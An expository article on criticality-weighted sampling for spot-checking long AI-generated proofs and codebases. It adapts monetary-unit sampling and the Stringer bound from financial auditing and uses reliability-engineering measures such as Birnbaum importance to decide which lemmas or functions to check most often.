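# Criticality-weighted sampling for checking proofs and codebases

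## Why check some parts of a proof or program more often than others?

Criticality-weighted sampling is a method for checking a proof or codebase that is too long to check in full. Reviewers pick parts at random, giving a higher chance to parts that more of the finished work relies on. The idea comes from financial auditing. Under monetary-unit sampling, every recorded dollar has the same chance of selection, so auditors are far more likely to check a million-dollar invoice than a ten-dollar one. Instead of invoices, reviewers sample lemmas (the intermediate statements on the way to a theorem) in a proof and functions in a program.

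AI systems now produce works of this length quickly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that reportedly fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Most AI-written mathematics is still in ordinary prose, and people do the final checking. *Danus* (Jihao Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that produced results in a day or two, which experts then typically took a week or two to check. According to *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), traditional code review also can no longer keep up with AI-written changes as they grow larger and more complex.

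Lean greatly reduces the amount people have to check, but what remains is very uneven. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean files behind ten proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026. A person has to read only 0.263% of the text to confirm that the formal statements mean what mathematicians think they mean. But that text relies on 218 terms defined in the files themselves rather than in the standard library. If one of those definitions is wrong, Lean has correctly checked a proof of a different statement.

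### Units, dependents and end results

A *unit* is the smallest part that someone checks as a whole, such as a lemma, a definition, a proof step or a function. The *checker* is the person, program or AI model that examines a unit and decides whether it is correct. An *end result* is a theorem or program behaviour that readers or users want to rely on.

A *dependency graph* has one node for each unit and an arrow from each unit to every unit it uses. For example, a lender's software might have four units. The function that reminds customers a payment is due and the function that calculates interest both use a function that counts the days between two dates, so each has an arrow to the day counter. The monthly statement prints the interest, so it has an arrow to the interest function.

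The *dependents* of a unit are all the units and end results that rely on it, directly or through others. The day counter's dependents are the reminder, the interest function and, through the interest function, the statement. A unit's *dependencies* are the units it relies on, directly or through others, so the statement's dependencies are the interest function and the day counter. Only the reminder and the statement are end results. A bug in the interest function can spoil only the statement, while a bug in the day counter can spoil both. The drawing would be the same if the four functions were two lemmas and two theorems.

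Real graphs are larger and messier. The Danus agents store each proved statement as a "fact" with links to the facts its proof uses. For one theorem about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence), they built up 3,157 facts and 8,616 links. Only 664 facts support the theorem. The rest belong to abandoned or parallel attempts, so a reviewer who drew facts at random from the whole graph would spend almost four checks in five on facts the theorem does not need. In a run of Pharos, the successor to Danus, Liu counts 273 facts, 4 of which ended up in the final proof.

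Leaving out the unused facts is already a crude form of weighting, since it gives them a weight of zero. The remaining facts also differ in how much depends on them. When the matroid paper's human authors went through the manuscript, they found one lemma without a valid argument. The lemma was true and had a short proof. It supported a lower bound, one of several properties the paper claims, but the main construction did not use it. In another project, the agents had relied on a reference with a faulty definition. Liu and colleagues report that the repair removed 23 facts, because Danus deletes a bad fact together with all its dependents.

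### What a plain random sample proves

Suppose a work has n units, f of them are wrong, and a checker who never errs examines b units, chosen so that every set of b is equally likely. Write C(n, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of n. Of those C(n, b) possible samples, C(n − f, b) contain only correct units. The chance of missing every error is therefore

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b).

If two of 40 units are wrong and a checker samples five, the chance of missing both is 76%. The same formula applies to *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a scheme for spot-checking whether a provider ran an AI model as promised. The paper notes that a sample can consist entirely of valid statements even though the whole is invalid.

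What should a reader conclude, then, from a clean sample? Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, answer with Bayes' rule. Let p be the reader's belief, before any check, that a text contains no false claims, and let q be the chance above that a bad text slips through. A good text always passes. After a pass, the probability that the text is good is

p / (p + (1 − p)q),

which they call the Predictive Value of Pass. As q approaches 1, this falls back to p, and the check has taught the reader nothing.

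Bańka and Chudziak tested this on FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims labeled by whether written and tabular evidence supports them. Good texts contained only supported claims, while bad texts also contained a fixed number of false or unsupported ones. For each setting, they built 1,000 texts of each type and ran 20 random audits on each text, using the dataset's labels in place of a perfect checker. With two bad claims per bad text and five claims checked per audit, a bad text of 10 claims passed 22.0% of the time. A bad text of 80 claims, which differed only in having 70 more supported claims, passed 88.0% of the time. If good and bad texts were equally likely to begin with, the probability that a passing text was good fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

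Suppose the harm from accepting a bad text is four times the benefit of accepting a good one. Then accepting a text makes sense only when the probability that it is good is at least 0.8. Five clean checks are enough to justify accepting the 10-claim text but not the 80-claim one.

If two claims are bad, a checker must examine 5 of 10 claims, or 40 of 80, to keep the value of a pass at 0.8 or higher. Keeping it at 0.9 or higher takes 7 checks of 10 claims, or 53 of 80. When the number of checks b is small next to the number of claims n, holding the miss chance to q₀ takes roughly (n/f) × ln(1/q₀) checks, where f is the number of bad claims. A work ten times as long with the same number of errors therefore needs about ten times as many checks.

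The experiment's results could hardly have differed from the formula's predictions (22.2% and 87.8%), because labels determined which claims were bad and a random number generator chose the sample. The experiment doesn't measure how many errors real AI-written texts contain or how well real checkers spot them. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge this, and add that real texts may contain claims of unequal importance and that the effect of non-uniform inspection remains to be studied. Both of these gaps bear directly on checking proofs and code.

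Plain sampling does much better when errors are common. In the same experiments, when a fifth of the claims were bad at every length, the value of a pass fell only from 0.819 to 0.761 between 10 and 80 claims. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *IMMACULATE* to audit commercial AI services. They assume that a provider who cheats will do so on at least 10% of requests, since cheating less would hardly be profitable. The number of checks needed then depends on that share and the desired confidence, not on the total number of requests. Even with a test that catches only one bad response in a hundred, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of exposing the cheating.

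### A low error rate and a sound conclusion

The *average error rate* is the share of units that are wrong, f/n, whatever their importance. A modest random sample can bound it tightly. If 299 randomly chosen units all turn out correct, a reviewer can rule out an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. In a work of a million units, that still leaves room for almost 10,000 wrong ones, and the sample doesn't show where they are. If exactly one unit is wrong, a checker who examines b units has a 1 − b/n chance of missing it, so a 95% chance of finding the error requires examining 95% of the work.

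Other guarantees also count all errors equally. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a rule that uses an AI's confidence in each decision to choose which ones a person should review. The rule limits the expected number of errors that escape review, as a fraction of all expected errors. This is useful when the decisions are separate and errors are about equally serious. But the few errors that escape could include one in a step that everything else depends on.

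Someone who wants to use a theorem cares whether there is an *outcome-changing error*, meaning an error or set of errors that leaves the conclusion unsupported or takes the damage past a threshold fixed in advance. The number of errors is a poor guide to this. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI checker from the same family of tools as Danus, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that experts confirmed the mistakes. All eleven main conclusions still held after revision. In a manuscript on a conjecture in representation theory, the same tool found a single error that broke the proof, after three other AI reviews had found nothing. Liu has a stake in OSVerify, but the contrast between these cases does not depend on how good the tool is.

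An error can make a statement strictly false and still do little harm. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) formalises statements from 50 papers in the Annals, one of the most selective journals in mathematics. AI audits found that 7 of the papers had left out an assumption without which the theorem fails. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and an expert would supply them without noticing.

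An error in one result can invalidate others that depend on it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three within a day because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two dependent papers used. The withdrawals were only 0.4% of the release, but that low rate doesn't help anyone building on one of the three papers.

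### A running example

The difference is easy to calculate for an invented proof project with 100 end results and 1,000 lemmas in three layers.

| Layer | Lemmas | End results each lemma supports | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Outer | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| All | 1,000 | | 2,800 |

The *criticality weight* of a unit is a number that reviewers assign before any checking, meant to bound how much damage an error in the unit could do to the end results. Here, a lemma's weight is the number of end results it supports, assuming all 100 results are worth the same. The weights total 2,800, so the average end result rests on 28 lemmas, including the 10 core lemmas that every result shares.

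If one lemma is wrong, the project is 99.9% correct whichever lemma it is. But an error in an outer lemma removes support from only one of the 100 end results, while an error in a core lemma removes support from all of them. A plain random sample is equally likely to catch either error, whereas a draw in proportion to weight is 100 times as likely to pick a given core lemma as a given outer one.

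In a second version of the example, the lemmas and the arrows among them are the same, but the 100 results are only steps toward one final theorem that uses all of them. That theorem is the only end result and depends on all 1,000 lemmas, so an error in even the most obscure outer lemma can leave it without a proof. Weighting each lemma by the number of end results it supports now gives every lemma a weight of 1, whatever its layer. Many famous theorems look more like this second version than the first.

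### The proposal

Before checking starts, the checker gives every unit of the proof or program a criticality weight, then draws units at random with probability proportional to weight. The work passes if all the drawn units are correct, and a statistical bound limits the chance that a work passes when its errors do more than a chosen amount of damage.

Sampling at random lets a reviewer make estimates about the units they didn't check. A reviewer could instead rank the units and check only the top fifty. *From Code Review to Code Critique* describes a tool of this kind, which picks out the regions of a code change that most deserve a reviewer's attention and grades them by severity. Reviewers may well find more bugs per hour by ranking, but they can't make estimates about the units outside the list, because those units had no chance of being selected.

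Each part of the proposal is already established in other work. The weighted sampling and the error bound come from auditing. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) shows how to sample transactions with weights that adapt during the audit, and to stop once the misstated share of the money is known to within a set margin at a set confidence. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applies dollar-weighted sampling to text. It uses AI models to read grant descriptions and selects descriptions for people to check in proportion to the dollars attached. Because many grants share one description, a description's weight is the total dollars of all the grants that use it, which amounts to a dependency graph one layer deep.

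For code, *Assay* (2026) scores each module (a file or group of files) by how often it has changed in the past 90 days and how many other modules use it, weighted equally. The score helps decide how much review a change needs, from passing tests up to a person's approval. The usage score stops growing at ten modules, so a module used by ten others gets the same usage score as one used by a thousand. *Assay* does not sample at random or give an error bound.

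The closest match to the whole method is a small open-source code checker listed on Glama, a directory of tools for AI models. It samples some of the files that its main review skipped, and one setting weights the sample by dependencies, adding 0.1 to a file's weight for each one, up to a maximum weight of 2. Judging by the code, it counts the files that a file uses and ignores the files that use it. That is the wrong direction for this purpose, because the lender's day counter would get the lowest weight in the program. The checker also estimates how many problems remain in the skipped files, but gives no bound on the error.

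As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test on a real proof or codebase that combines all three parts: weights from a dependency graph, random sampling in proportion to those weights, and a proven limit on outcome-changing errors.

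## How do auditors use monetary-unit sampling?

Auditors developed this kind of sampling for accounts, where every entry already has a monetary value. Typically, an auditor wants to know whether the total of a company's accounts receivable, which lists how much each customer owes, is badly overstated. Checking one entry can mean writing to the customer or finding a signed delivery note, so auditors rarely check them all.

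Before sampling, the auditor sets a *materiality threshold* (M), the smallest misstatement that would make the accounts unacceptable. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report from the US National Research Council, cites the American standard, under which an error is material if correcting it would probably have changed the judgement of a reasonable person who relied on the accounts. The auditor also sets a *risk limit* (α), the largest acceptable chance of passing accounts that contain a material error, commonly 5%.

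### Drawing dollars

Monetary-unit sampling is the auditors' version of *probability-proportional-to-size sampling*, in which a unit's chance of selection is proportional to a known size. The auditor treats the ledger as one long line of dollars, entry after entry, and picks dollars at equal distances along it. Swinamer (1996), in *Statistical Methods in Auditing*, gives an example with $50,000 and four draws, which makes the interval $12,500. The first dollar is chosen at random from the first 12,500, and in the example it is dollar 3,098. Adding the interval three times gives dollars 15,598, 28,098 and 40,598. The auditor then checks the whole entry that holds each chosen dollar.

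The table applies those four draws to an invented ledger.

| Entry | Recorded amount | Position in the line of dollars | Chance of selection | Dollar drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 1–1,000 | 8% | |
| B | $10,000 | 1,001–11,000 | 80% | 3,098 |
| C | $4,000 | 11,001–15,000 | 32% | |
| D | $9,000 | 15,001–24,000 | 72% | 15,598 |
| E | $6,000 | 24,001–30,000 | 48% | 28,098 |
| F | $12,000 | 30,001–42,000 | 96% | 40,598 |
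| G | $8,000 | 42,001–50,000 | 64% | |

Entry B is ten times as large as entry A and ten times as likely to come up. Of the 12,500 possible starting points, 1,000 lead to A and 10,000 lead to B. In general, an entry of z dollars in a ledger of Z dollars has an *inclusion probability*, the chance that it ends up among the checked entries, of

n × z / Z,

where n is the number of draws. An entry larger than the interval is certain to come up, so auditors take such entries out and check them separately. Entries recorded at zero never come up, and auditors have to look at those separately too.

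### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a share p of the recorded dollars sits in entries that are completely false. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below α, the auditor would have been unlikely to see a clean sample, and can rule out a share that large. The largest share the auditor can't rule out makes the probability exactly α, which gives

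p = 1 − α^(1/n).

At 95% confidence this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3.00. After 100 draws that find no misstatement, the bound is 2.95%, or $295,000 in a ledger of $10 million. The bound also holds when entries are only partly false, because the same amount of misstatement then affects more recorded dollars and a draw is more likely to land on one of them.

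The arithmetic is the same as for the 299 clean units that rule out an error rate of 1%, except that the error rate is now a share of dollars, and the number of entries doesn't appear in the formula. An auditor therefore worries about one wrong entry worth $400,000 but not about ten thousand wrong entries worth a dollar each.

Auditors can also use this calculation in reverse to choose a sample size. Ruling out a misstatement of $500,000 in $10 million, which is 5%, takes 59 clean draws, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Auditors often need fewer, because the sample isn't their only evidence. *Error Estimation* (Pinto, 2024) gives the usual formula, in which the overall risk is the product of four chances: that material errors arise, that the company's own controls miss them, that the auditor's other procedures miss them, and that the sample misses them. If the auditor puts the first at 100%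 and the next two at 50% each, an overall risk of 5% allows a 20% risk in the sample, and 32 clean draws are enough. The smaller sample is justified only if the auditor has good grounds for the two 50% estimates.

The derivation also assumes independent draws, but one random start determines every draw at a fixed interval. In the worst case, the false dollars sit at the same positions in every interval, so either every draw hits one or none does. A hundred draws then miss a 5% misstatement 95% of the time, just as a single draw would. Auditors can make such patterns unlikely by shuffling the entries first.

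Cell sampling avoids the problem by having the auditor pick a separate random dollar inside each interval. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the false shares of the n intervals, the chance of missing everything is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the average of the shares, so the clean-sample bound holds whatever the order of the entries. Horgan (1994), in *Monetary-unit sampling*, reports that a 1979 handbook by Leslie, Teitlebaum and Anderson recommended cell sampling for this reason and because it is hardly more work.

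### Why ordinary confidence intervals failed

Survey statisticians already had a standard way to put a 95% upper bound on the total error in a population. They scaled up the average error in a sample and added about 1.64 standard errors. This method relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when errors are rare.

Errors in accounts are often rare. The National Research Council report cites a study of 55 audits of accounts receivable in which the median share of wrong entries was 2.4%, even though the researchers had picked those audits because they contained many errors. Horgan calculates that if 1% of entries are wrong, a simple random sample of 30 contains no errors 74% of the time, and a sample of 60 contains none 55% of the time. When a sample contains no errors, the estimated error and its standard error are both zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero.

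Auditors could instead estimate the correct total directly from the average corrected amount, but that estimate varies from sample to sample even when the accounts contain no errors. Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, objected in 1963 that an auditor should draw the same conclusion from every sample without errors.

Finding one or two errors doesn't help much. If both are small, the standard error is small too, and an auditor who relies on it is assuming that the rest of the ledger holds no large errors. Anderson and Teitlebaum pointed out in 1973 that this assumption is what the auditor set out to prove.

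In 1975, Neter and Loebbecke tested confidence intervals based on the normal approximation. They built test ledgers from four real sets of accounts and drew 600 samples from each. For one manufacturer's receivables, with 0.5% of entries wrong and all of them overstated, intervals computed from 100 dollar-weighted draws contained the true total 5.2% of the time instead of the intended 95.4%. Sampling by dollars doesn't fix the normal approximation, so auditors needed a new bound as well as a new way of sampling.

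Confidence intervals become more reliable only slowly as auditors check more entries. The National Research Council report reproduces a simulation by Frost and Tamura in which 1% of entries were overstated. The true error should exceed the upper end of a 95% interval 2.5% of the time, but it did so 48.5% of the time with 100 checked entries and 14.4% of the time with 800.

Several people worked out parts of the solution. Survey statisticians had been selecting groups with probability proportional to size since 1943, and W. Edwards Deming suggested in 1960 that a single dollar could be the sampling unit. Van Heerden published a version in the Netherlands in 1961 that sampled guilders. Stringer, who had worked on the problem since the late 1950s, presented a method in 1963 he had developed with Frederick Stephan of Princeton. According to the National Research Council report, their plan was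 apparently the original form of monetary-unit sampling. According to Horgan, however, Stringer chose whole entries from groups of similar size, and Anderson and Teitlebaum combined his bound with dollar draws ten years later. Stringer never published a derivation of the bound, which caused difficulties for later statisticians.

### Partial errors and the Stringer bound

Many wrong entries are only partly wrong. The *tainting* of an entry is the misstated fraction of its recorded amount:

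tainting = (recorded amount − correct amount) / recorded amount.

If the ledger lists $5,000 and the customer owes $3,000, the tainting is 40%, and the auditor treats every dollar in the entry as 40 cents overstated. The total misstatement equals the average tainting over all recorded dollars multiplied by the ledger total. The auditor therefore needs an upper bound on an average of numbers between 0 and 1, most of which are 0.

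Let p(j) be the upper limit on the share of false dollars when j of the n draws turn out to be completely false. It is the value of p at which j or fewer false draws would have probability α:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summed over k from 0 to j.

With j = 0 this is the clean-sample formula again. Stringer's bound starts there and adds a smaller amount for each error. If the auditor finds m errors and ranks their taintings from largest to smallest as t₁, t₂, …, tₘ, the bound on the misstatement is

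Z × [p(0) + (p(1) − p(0)) t₁ + (p(2) − p(1)) t₂ + … + (p(m) − p(m − 1)) tₘ].

Auditors usually take the limits from the Poisson distribution, which is slightly more cautious and needs only one short table. At 95% confidence the limits for zero, one and two errors are 3.00, 4.75 and 6.30, each divided by the number of draws. Suppose an auditor makes 100 draws on a ledger of $10 million and finds two wrong entries, with taintings of 100% and 40%.

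| Source of the term | Step in the limit | Tainting | Contribution | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the sample may have missed | 3.00% | 100% (assumed) | 3.00% | $300,000 |
| Largest tainting | 4.75% − 3.00% = 1.75% | 100% | 1.75% | $175,000 |
| Next tainting | 6.30% − 4.75% = 1.55% | 40% | 0.62% | $62,000 |
| Upper bound | | | 5.37% | $537,000 |

With exact binomial limits (2.95%, 4.66% and 6.16%), the bound is 5.26%. The ranking matters because each step is smaller than the last, so matching the largest tainting with the largest step gives a more cautious bound.

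The best single estimate of the misstatement is far lower than the bound. The two taintings add up to 1.4, which over 100 draws gives 1.4%, or $140,000. More than half of the bound comes from the first row, which the auditor would have to allow for even if the sample had no errors.

If M is $600,000, the auditor accepts the ledger because the $537,000 bound is below M. If M is $500,000, the auditor can't accept it yet, and either makes more draws or asks the company to correct its figures. A bound above M doesn't show that a material error exists. The risk limit restricts how often auditors accept bad accounts, but not how often they delay accepting good ones.

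### How cautious the bound is

In tests, the Stringer bound has almost always been too cautious. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, simulated ledgers of 10,000 entries with many small amounts and a few very large ones. They introduced errors into a chosen share of the entries, drew 1,000 dollar-weighted samples for each setting, and counted how often the bound was at least as large as the true misstatement. A 95% bound should be that large in 95% of samples. When taintings were spread evenly over a fixed range, the Stringer bound was that large in 98.8% to 100% of samples.

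The bound can be several times too large. Berger and colleagues divided its average by the 95th percentile of the estimated misstatement, a ratio that should be close to 1 for a well-fitting bound. With 2% of entries wrong and taintings between 10% and 30%, the ratio was 3.89 at 100 draws and 1.93 at 500. With 10% of entries wrong and taintings between 50% and 70%, it was only 1.08 at 500 draws. The excess is largest when errors are rare and slight, because the bound's first term assumes that any undetected error has a tainting of 100%. Auditors of such accounts will often demand extra checks or corrections even when the ledger is sound.

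Statisticians took decades to establish even part of the theory behind the Stringer bound. The National Research Council report found no proof that the bound always reaches its stated confidence, and no intuitive explanation of the formula. Bickel proved a partial result in 1992. *On the asymptotic behaviour of the Stringer bound* (Pap and van Zuijlen, 1996) then showed that in large samples the bound reaches its stated confidence whenever that confidence is at least 50%.

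For large n, the Stringer bound at 95% confidence is close to the average tainting in the sample plus 1.64 × c/√n, where c is a measure of the spread of the taintings. A bound with exactly the right confidence would use their standard deviation, σ, instead of c. The number c is never smaller than σ, and for some patterns of tainting it is many times larger. The two are equal when every entry is either entirely right or entirely false, so for errors of that kind the Stringer bound is almost exactly as large as it needs to be in large samples.

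When α is above one half, the inequality reverses and the bound is too low. No auditor would accept a risk that high, but the reversal rules out a proof for every α. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, mention a case in which the bound falls short of its stated confidence. At the 5% risk limit that auditors use, the proof covers large samples, but for a sample of 100 only simulation supports the bound.

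### Bounds with a proof, and a tighter one

Pap and van Zuijlen (2000) also analyse a simple randomised rule. If a dollar has a tainting of 40%, the auditor randomly counts it as completely false with probability 40% and as completely right otherwise. The number of false dollars then follows a binomial distribution, so the upper limit p(j) is valid at every sample size without approximation. In the $10 million example, the rule gives 6.30% with probability 0.4 and 4.75% with probability 0.6, which averages to the Stringer bound of 5.37%. The drawback is that two auditors with identical findings can reach different verdicts on the same ledger.

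More recent work offers proven bounds that don't need this trick. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) gives a guaranteed upper bound on the average of any quantity with a known maximum. *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) describes a test for audit samples that lets the auditor stop as soon as a running score reaches 1/α. Auditors can also use AI predictions to guide such sequential audits, and election auditors have developed further bounds.

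Fienberg, Neter and Leitch proposed a bound that is considerably tighter than Stringer's once the auditor finds errors. Their method sorts taintings into 101 classes, from 0 to 100 cents per dollar, and searches for the worst set of class shares that the sample doesn't rule out. The calculation grew so quickly that in the 1970s they ran it, on a large IBM 370, only for samples with up to seven errors. *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* summarises later comparisons in which two more bounds, one built on a gamma distribution and one on Bayesian reasoning, were also much tighter than Stringer's.

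Berger and colleagues propose a bound from *empirical likelihood*, a method that assumes no particular shape for the error distribution. Each of the n sampled taintings starts with a weight of 1/n. To test a candidate total misstatement Y, the auditor changes the weights as little as possible until the weighted average matches Y. Let ℓ(Y) be the sum of log(n × weight) over the sample, which is 0 for equal weights and falls as the weights become less equal. In large samples, −2ℓ(Y) for the true total follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The 95% upper bound is the largest Y for which −2ℓ(Y) is at most 2.71.

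In the simulations with evenly spread taintings, this bound covered the true misstatement between 93.1% and 100% of the time, and its average was 1.02 to 1.35 times the benchmark. These figures are much better than Stringer's. But the bound was less reliable when a few errors were total. With 100 draws, 2% of entries wrong, and a tenth of those completely false, coverage fell to 85.7%.

The new method also gives no result when a sample contains no errors, because every tainting is then zero and no change of weights can produce a positive average. In the settings with 2% of entries wrong and 100 draws, about 13% of samples contained no errors, and Berger and colleagues left those samples out when they computed coverage. Anyone who expects to find no errors, as a reviewer of a finished proof may, still has to rely on the 1 − α^(1/n) bound.

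### What the method assumes

The auditor must know the size of every item before drawing the sample. A ledger already provides these sizes as recorded amounts. A lemma or function has no recorded amount, so its criticality weight must serve as its size.

All the formulas above assume that no error is larger than the recorded amount. An entry of $5,000 can be overstated by at most $5,000, so a tainting never exceeds 100%, and a single draw can represent only a bounded amount of undetected error. The assumption fits accounts receivable well. The National Research Council report finds that errors in these accounts are mostly overstatements, and that a noticeable share overstate the entire amount, for example when a customer has paid and nobody recorded the payment.

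Monetary-unit sampling requires errors to add up. Two overstatements of $200,000 each make a ledger wrong by $400,000, wherever they are. But two wrong lemmas beneath the same theorem may do no more damage than one.

Finally, the auditor must reach a correct verdict on each drawn entry. Pinto uses the term non-sampling risk for the chance that the sample contains an error and the auditor overlooks it. For instance, a customer might confirm a balance without looking it up. The bounds don't account for this risk, so they give a careless check the same weight as a careful one.

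### Understated and missing entries

The method handles understatements poorly. Suppose a company owes a supplier $100,000 but has recorded only $100. The entry has a tiny chance of selection because the auditor samples in proportion to recorded amounts. If the auditor does select it, its tainting is −999, or −99,900%, and understatements have no fixed limit from which to calculate a bound.

This matters more for some accounts than for others. The National Research Council report cites a study that found mostly understatements in accounts payable, the money a company owes. In inventory, overstatements and understatements were about equally common.

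Auditors have tried different ways of letting understatements offset overstatements. In Swinamer's example, a sample of 100 draws from $10 million contains two overstatements, with taintings of 20% and 10%, and two understatements, with taintings of 15% and 25%. The overstatements alone give a Stringer bound of $344,200. One adjustment subtracts only the understatement that the sample establishes with 95% confidence, $5,900, leaving $338,300. Another subtracts the full estimated understatement of $40,000, leaving $304,200.

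Berger and colleagues tested the second adjustment, and coverage of the nominal 95% bound fell as low as 68.4%. Coverage got worse with more draws. With 2% of entries overstated and 10% understated, it was 76.4% at 100 draws, 72.1% at 200 and 68.4% at 500. The adjustment leaves no margin for error in the estimated understatement. The cautious part of the Stringer bound masked this problem, but that part shrinks as draws increase. The empirical-likelihood bound did much better in the same tests, with coverage between 92.3% and 97.6%.

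No adjustment helps with an entry that is missing altogether. An unrecorded debt adds no dollars to the line, so its chance of selection is zero, however large it is and however many draws the auditor makes. A proof that skips a necessary case has the same problem, since the missing case has no lemma to draw. To find missing entries, auditors instead sample suppliers' bills, delivery notes or payments made after the end of the year, and check whether each one appears in the ledger.

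## When does an error in one part change the final result?

The harm from a wrong lemma or function depends on what relies on it and whether anything else can take its place, whereas a dollar of misstatement in a ledger does the same harm wherever it appears.

### Four kinds of error

The worst case is a false lemma that the conclusion needs. In *Some instructive mathematical errors*, Brent (2021) traces an error from a 2016 journal article into a later preprint. The article contains a false identity linking the Riemann zeta function to a similar sum over the prime numbers. At s = 2, one side of the identity is about 1.2159 and the other about 1.2230, so a short calculation would have exposed the error. Léo Agélas borrowed the argument for the central lemma of the preprint, which claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The lemma is false, so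 the preprint doesn't prove the hypothesis, which may still be true.

A lemma can also be true even though its proof is wrong. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to translate the literature on finite simple groups into Lean, separates errors in a statement from errors in its proof. Results that depend on a lemma use only its statement, so if the statement is true, they don't need to change once somebody supplies a valid proof.

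An error in one step can sometimes be repaired quickly. ChatGPT drafted a proof about matching integers to distinct multiples, and one step needed a rule that never sends two inputs to the same output, but the draft's rule sometimes did. According to *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the automated prover Aristotle substituted a working rule while producing the Lean version, and the human authors noticed only after it had finished.

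Other repairs take much longer. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but a referee found a gap. Wiles was close to giving up in September 1994 before he found a way past it. In 1879 Kempe published a wrong proof that four colours are enough for any map, and in 1880 Tait published another. Each stood for 11 years, and the first correct proof appeared in 1976.

A checker who finds a broken proof of a lemma often can't tell whether the lemma is false or only unproved. Checkers therefore need to decide before sampling whether a gap that someone later repairs counts as an error. If they define an outcome-changing error as one that leaves the conclusion unsupported, the gap counts until someone repairs it.

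A false lemma does less harm when the final result can be proved another way. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes AI agents that formalised a paper on an Erdős–Graham problem. One estimate in their working plan was false because its assumptions allowed a logarithm to be zero, which reduced the claim to 1 ≤ 0. The agents corrected the estimate and then proved all four target theorems, so the theorems didn't need the cases where the original estimate failed.

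Finally, an error may be in a part that the conclusion doesn't depend on. In the Danus matroid project, every fact left over from abandoned attempts could be false without affecting the theorem.

### Parts in series and redundant parts

Reliability engineers describe such cases with a *structure function*. For a system with n parts, xᵢ is 1 if part i works and 0 if it has failed. The structure function φ(x₁, …, xₙ) is 1 if the whole system works when its parts are in those states, and 0 if it doesn't. In a proof, a lemma can count as working if it is true.

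Parts are *in series* if the system needs all of them:

φ = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ.

Parts are *redundant* if any one of them is enough:

φ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₙ).

The lender's software from earlier has two end results, so it has two structure functions. The monthly statement needs the day counter, the interest function and its own printing code, all in series. The reminder needs the day counter and its own code. If only the interest function fails, the statement's φ drops to 0 and the reminder's stays at 1. If the day counter fails, both drop to 0. With a value vₖ for each end result, the total damage is

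D = Σ vₖ (1 − φₖ), summed over all end results.

*Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) defines a structure function as *monotone* if repairing a part never makes the system fail, and a part as *irrelevant* if its state never affects φ, whatever the states of the other parts. An abandoned lemma is irrelevant in this sense. A lemma that the proof can bypass by a second route is relevant, but its failure changes the result only if the second route fails too.

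Programs are not always monotone, so fixing one error can make a correct result wrong. Suppose the day counter returns one day too many, and the interest function subtracts a day to compensate. The statement is correct although both functions are wrong, and fixing only the day counter would make the statement wrong. Reviewers who know about such a pair should check the two functions together.

Redundancy also protects programs less than it protects proofs. A backup day counter helps if the first one crashes, but not if the first one returns a wrong number without raising an error. A theorem with two separate proofs still holds if either is valid, even when nobody has noticed the error in the other.

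An ordinary dependency graph shows every dependency as necessary, and it leaves out alternative proofs that nobody has written yet. Counting a lemma's dependents, a common way to estimate its importance, can therefore overstate the damage from an error, since the results that use the lemma may be provable without it. The count is still a cautious starting point for sampling weights.

### Birnbaum importance

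A structure function shows whether a part can matter, but not how likely it is to matter. In 1969 Zygmund Birnbaum proposed a measure that also uses the chance that each part works. Let h be the chance that the whole system works. The *Birnbaum importance* of part i is

(h if part i works) − (h if part i fails).

When parts fail independently, this equals the probability that the other parts are in a state where part i decides the outcome. With three parts in series, each 90% reliable, the system works with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if a given part works, and never works if that part fails. With two redundant parts of the same reliability, the system always works if a given part works, and works with probability 0.9 if that part fails.

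| System, with every part 90% reliable | If the part works | If the part fails | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts in series: any part | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Two redundant parts: either part | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One part in series with a redundant pair: the single part | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| The same system: either part of the pair | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Rausand points out in *Component Importance* that a part's importance doesn't depend on its own reliability. Three parts in series with reliabilities of 99%, 95% and 90% have importances of 0.855, 0.891 and 0.941. The least reliable part is the most important because the other two are the most likely to work. Engineers multiply a part's importance by its chance of failure to find how much a perfect version would improve the system's reliability. When every part is 90% reliable, the gain is 0.081 for a part in the series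 of three and 0.01 for a part in the redundant pair. A reviewer who reliably finds and fixes any error in a part improves the system by the same amount.

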